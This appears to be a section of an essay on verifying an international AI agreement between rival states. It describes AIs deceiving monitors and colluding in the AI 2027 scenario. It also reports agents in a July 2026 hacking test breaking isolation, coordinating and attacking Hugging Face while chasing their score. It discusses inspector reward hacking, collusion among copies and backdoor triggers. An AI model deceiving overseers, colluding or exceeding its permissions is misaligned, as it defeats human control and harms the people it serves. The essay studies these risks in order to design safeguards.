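A joint system could avoid arguments between two inspectors if both countries trusted its hardware and its model. Rivals have found it difficult to trust even the hardware. In nuclear disarmament, a warhead's owner fears that a device for confirming the warhead is genuine will leak how it works, while the inspector fears that the owner has rigged the device. Researchers at Princeton built a prototype around a processor from 1975, reasoning that nobody would have hidden a backdoor for warhead inspections in a chip that old.

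AI hardware is far more complex. In 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over suspected backdoors in its H20 chips, and Nvidia denied that there were any. Similarly, *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) warns that American data centres rely on Chinese manufacturers for key components, many of which an adversary could compromise.

Working side by side would also spread knowledge. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement of Plan A proposed placing Chinese officials and researchers in American laboratories, and Americans in Chinese ones. Another replied that if either side discovered a very efficient way to build superintelligence, both governments would know about it and could use it secretly. A joint team should therefore work on the inspection tool in a separate building, with no access to either country's frontier research.

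*AI 2027* shows how a joint system could fail even if both governments wanted it to work. In both of the scenario's endings, the United States and China replace their AI systems with a jointly designed one called Consensus-1, which is supposed to enforce peace between them.

In the "race" ending, each country's AI secretly pursues its own aims. The two AIs propose Consensus-1 and design both it and the hardware it runs on. International monitors watch the old systems being replaced and see nothing wrong. But the treaty is really a bargain between the two AIs. Consensus-1 inherits their aims and later kills almost everyone.

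In the "slowdown" ending, the American AI is loyal to its operators, but the Chinese AI, DeepCent-2, secretly offers to betray China in exchange for resources in space. The AIs write an attractive public treaty as a decoy, and Consensus-1 enforces their secret bargain. The American AI tells the White House about the bargain, while China's leaders believe they have signed a fair peace.

Earlier in that ending, the Americans offer to prove that DeepCent-2 is untrustworthy if China lets them examine its weights. China refuses, suspecting a trick, but agrees to run American-designed tests in its own data centres. DeepCent-2 passes, but the Americans then ask how long it has been in charge of security there, because it could have tampered with the tests.

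The story illustrates a weakness in joint construction, though it is not evidence that its events will happen, and its AIs are far more capable than an inspector needs to be. Two builders cannot check each other's work if both have handed it to AIs they don't understand. Plan A tries to avoid this. People negotiate the agreement, the ceiling keeps AI well below superintelligence for years, and AIs from different companies and countries watch one another and report anything suspicious to people. These AIs might still collude, so the people receiving the reports need other evidence as well.

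The safest candidate for countries to build together is a tool simple enough for each country's engineers to examine without AI, such as a power meter or a program that compares hashes. Premise 4 is much weaker for such a tool than for an AI that enforces a treaty by itself.

### An international body

An agreement with dozens of members would need a neutral secretariat to carry out inspections, because dozens of countries cannot all inspect one another. Andersson Sundén and colleagues add that governments find it harder to dismiss a neutral secretariat's findings as politically motivated. The International Atomic Energy Agency carries out about 3,000 verification activities a year at more than 1,300 sites. In the Uppsala data, institutional inspectors used remote monitoring, such as cameras and seals, eight to nine times as often as inspectors from rival states.

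One proposal is for a new organisation that would continuously monitor electricity use, chip exports and cloud services, and send inspectors when something looked wrong. Under existing treaties, states tend not to request a special inspection when the suspected violator has a powerful ally. Some of the new organisation's inspections would start automatically, so nobody would have to make an accusation, though a powerful state could still turn the inspectors away.

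An inspection agency would struggle to recruit and keep staff. Inspectors at the nuclear and chemical weapons agencies earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at frontier AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million. Inspection rules would also need constant revision, because AI capabilities change every 6 to 24 months. An agency with these constraints is unlikely to train a frontier model, but it could adapt an open-weight one and pay outside experts to attack it.

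Staff who run the system could also leak confidential information to their home governments. *Article IX*, part of a draft treaty on the website for Yudkowsky and Soares' book, would place an international agency's auditors inside high-risk organisations. They would report to an Executive Council, with as much sensitive information as possible kept confidential. The agency could reduce the risk of leaks by letting its staff see only the verdict from a confidential inspection unless the verdict is disputed.

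The historical record suggests starting with mutual inspection between the United States and China, and creating an international body when other countries join. The body could take over inspections in those countries first, since the United States and China have less to hide there than at home.

### Whether the AI itself can be trusted

An honest builder and a neutral operator could still deploy a model that does something neither intended. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 were supposed to be taking a test of their hacking ability. METR reported in August that about 1,200 agents meant to be isolated from one another had exchanged messages on a shared board, and about 700 had joined the attack. They seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the test would score them. Amodei wrote that individual agents sacrificed themselves for the success of the group. According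 to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, the state of California alleges in a lawsuit that this was one of 80 incidents at OpenAI that showed a "loss of control".

Those agents had a hacking task and hacking tools, so the incident is weak evidence of how a sealed model that reads a file and answers yes or no would behave. It is much more relevant to agents that search a rival's network for violations or shut down the rival's equipment. If an American inspection agent attacked a Chinese server that it had no permission to enter, Beijing would not know whether the cause was a malfunction or an order from Washington.

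An AI agent's interest in its score could also distort inspections. Suppose a developer rewards an AI inspector whenever nobody later finds a violation at a site the inspector approved. The inspector could earn the reward by finding every violation or by hiding the ones it missed. The scoring system should therefore run on separate machines that the inspector cannot access, and people should test the inspector by planting some violations whose locations it cannot look up.

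The messages between supposedly isolated agents weaken another safeguard. A government might run ten copies of an AI inspector and act only if eight agree. If the copies can communicate, their agreement may be no stronger evidence than one copy's judgment. Engineers should physically block communication between copies where they can, and at least one check should use evidence that no AI produced.

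The investigation was also difficult. Three researchers, two of them from METR, spent six days at OpenAI, and there was so much material that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents. One of the three, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the agents' work was often "missing key details, wrong, overconfident, or really hard to understand", as Mother Jones reported. Officials who had to decide quickly whether an enforcement system had attacked the wrong target might also have to rely on AI to judge whether the system was reliable.

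Current AI agents should not have the power to punish anyone. They can sort evidence and suggest where to look, within limits that ordinary software enforces. An operator should run no more agents than its staff can supervise.

### An order of checks for a distrustful party

A government or company deciding whether to accept a rival's system should make four checks. The order matters because each check can catch problems that the earlier ones miss.

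1. **Inspect the training record.** The party should see the data, the code, the instructions and a list of everyone who changed them. If the builder adapted an open-weight model, the party can repeat the extra training and compare the results. This could expose a hidden loyalty added during adaptation, but not one that was already in the original model.
2. **Test the model independently.** The party should write its own tests and keep them secret. It can plant violations, swap the countries' names, and question separate copies about the same decision to see whether their explanations conflict. Tests can miss a loyalty that appears only after a secret signal. If the signal is a sequence of six words from a list of 2,000, there are 64 billion billion possibilities, and trying a million every second would take about two million years.
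3. **Run it on its own hardware.** The party should load the exact weights that it tested onto machines that neither the builder nor any AI under inspection controls. This prevents the builder from replacing the model or changing its answers remotely. A strict format for inputs also makes a secret signal harder to send. The other side can run the same model on the same evidence and compare the answers.
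4. **Keep human decision over consequences.** A finding by the AI should lead to a visit or a request for an explanation. Named officials should then examine evidence that does not come from the model before they impose a sanction. They need enough time and staff to disagree with the model, or their approval will be a formality.

Some builders will refuse the first check to protect trade secrets. The party can still use the system if it can make the other three checks, but it should treat an accusation only as a reason to investigate, and not treat a finding of "no violation" as evidence that a site is clean.
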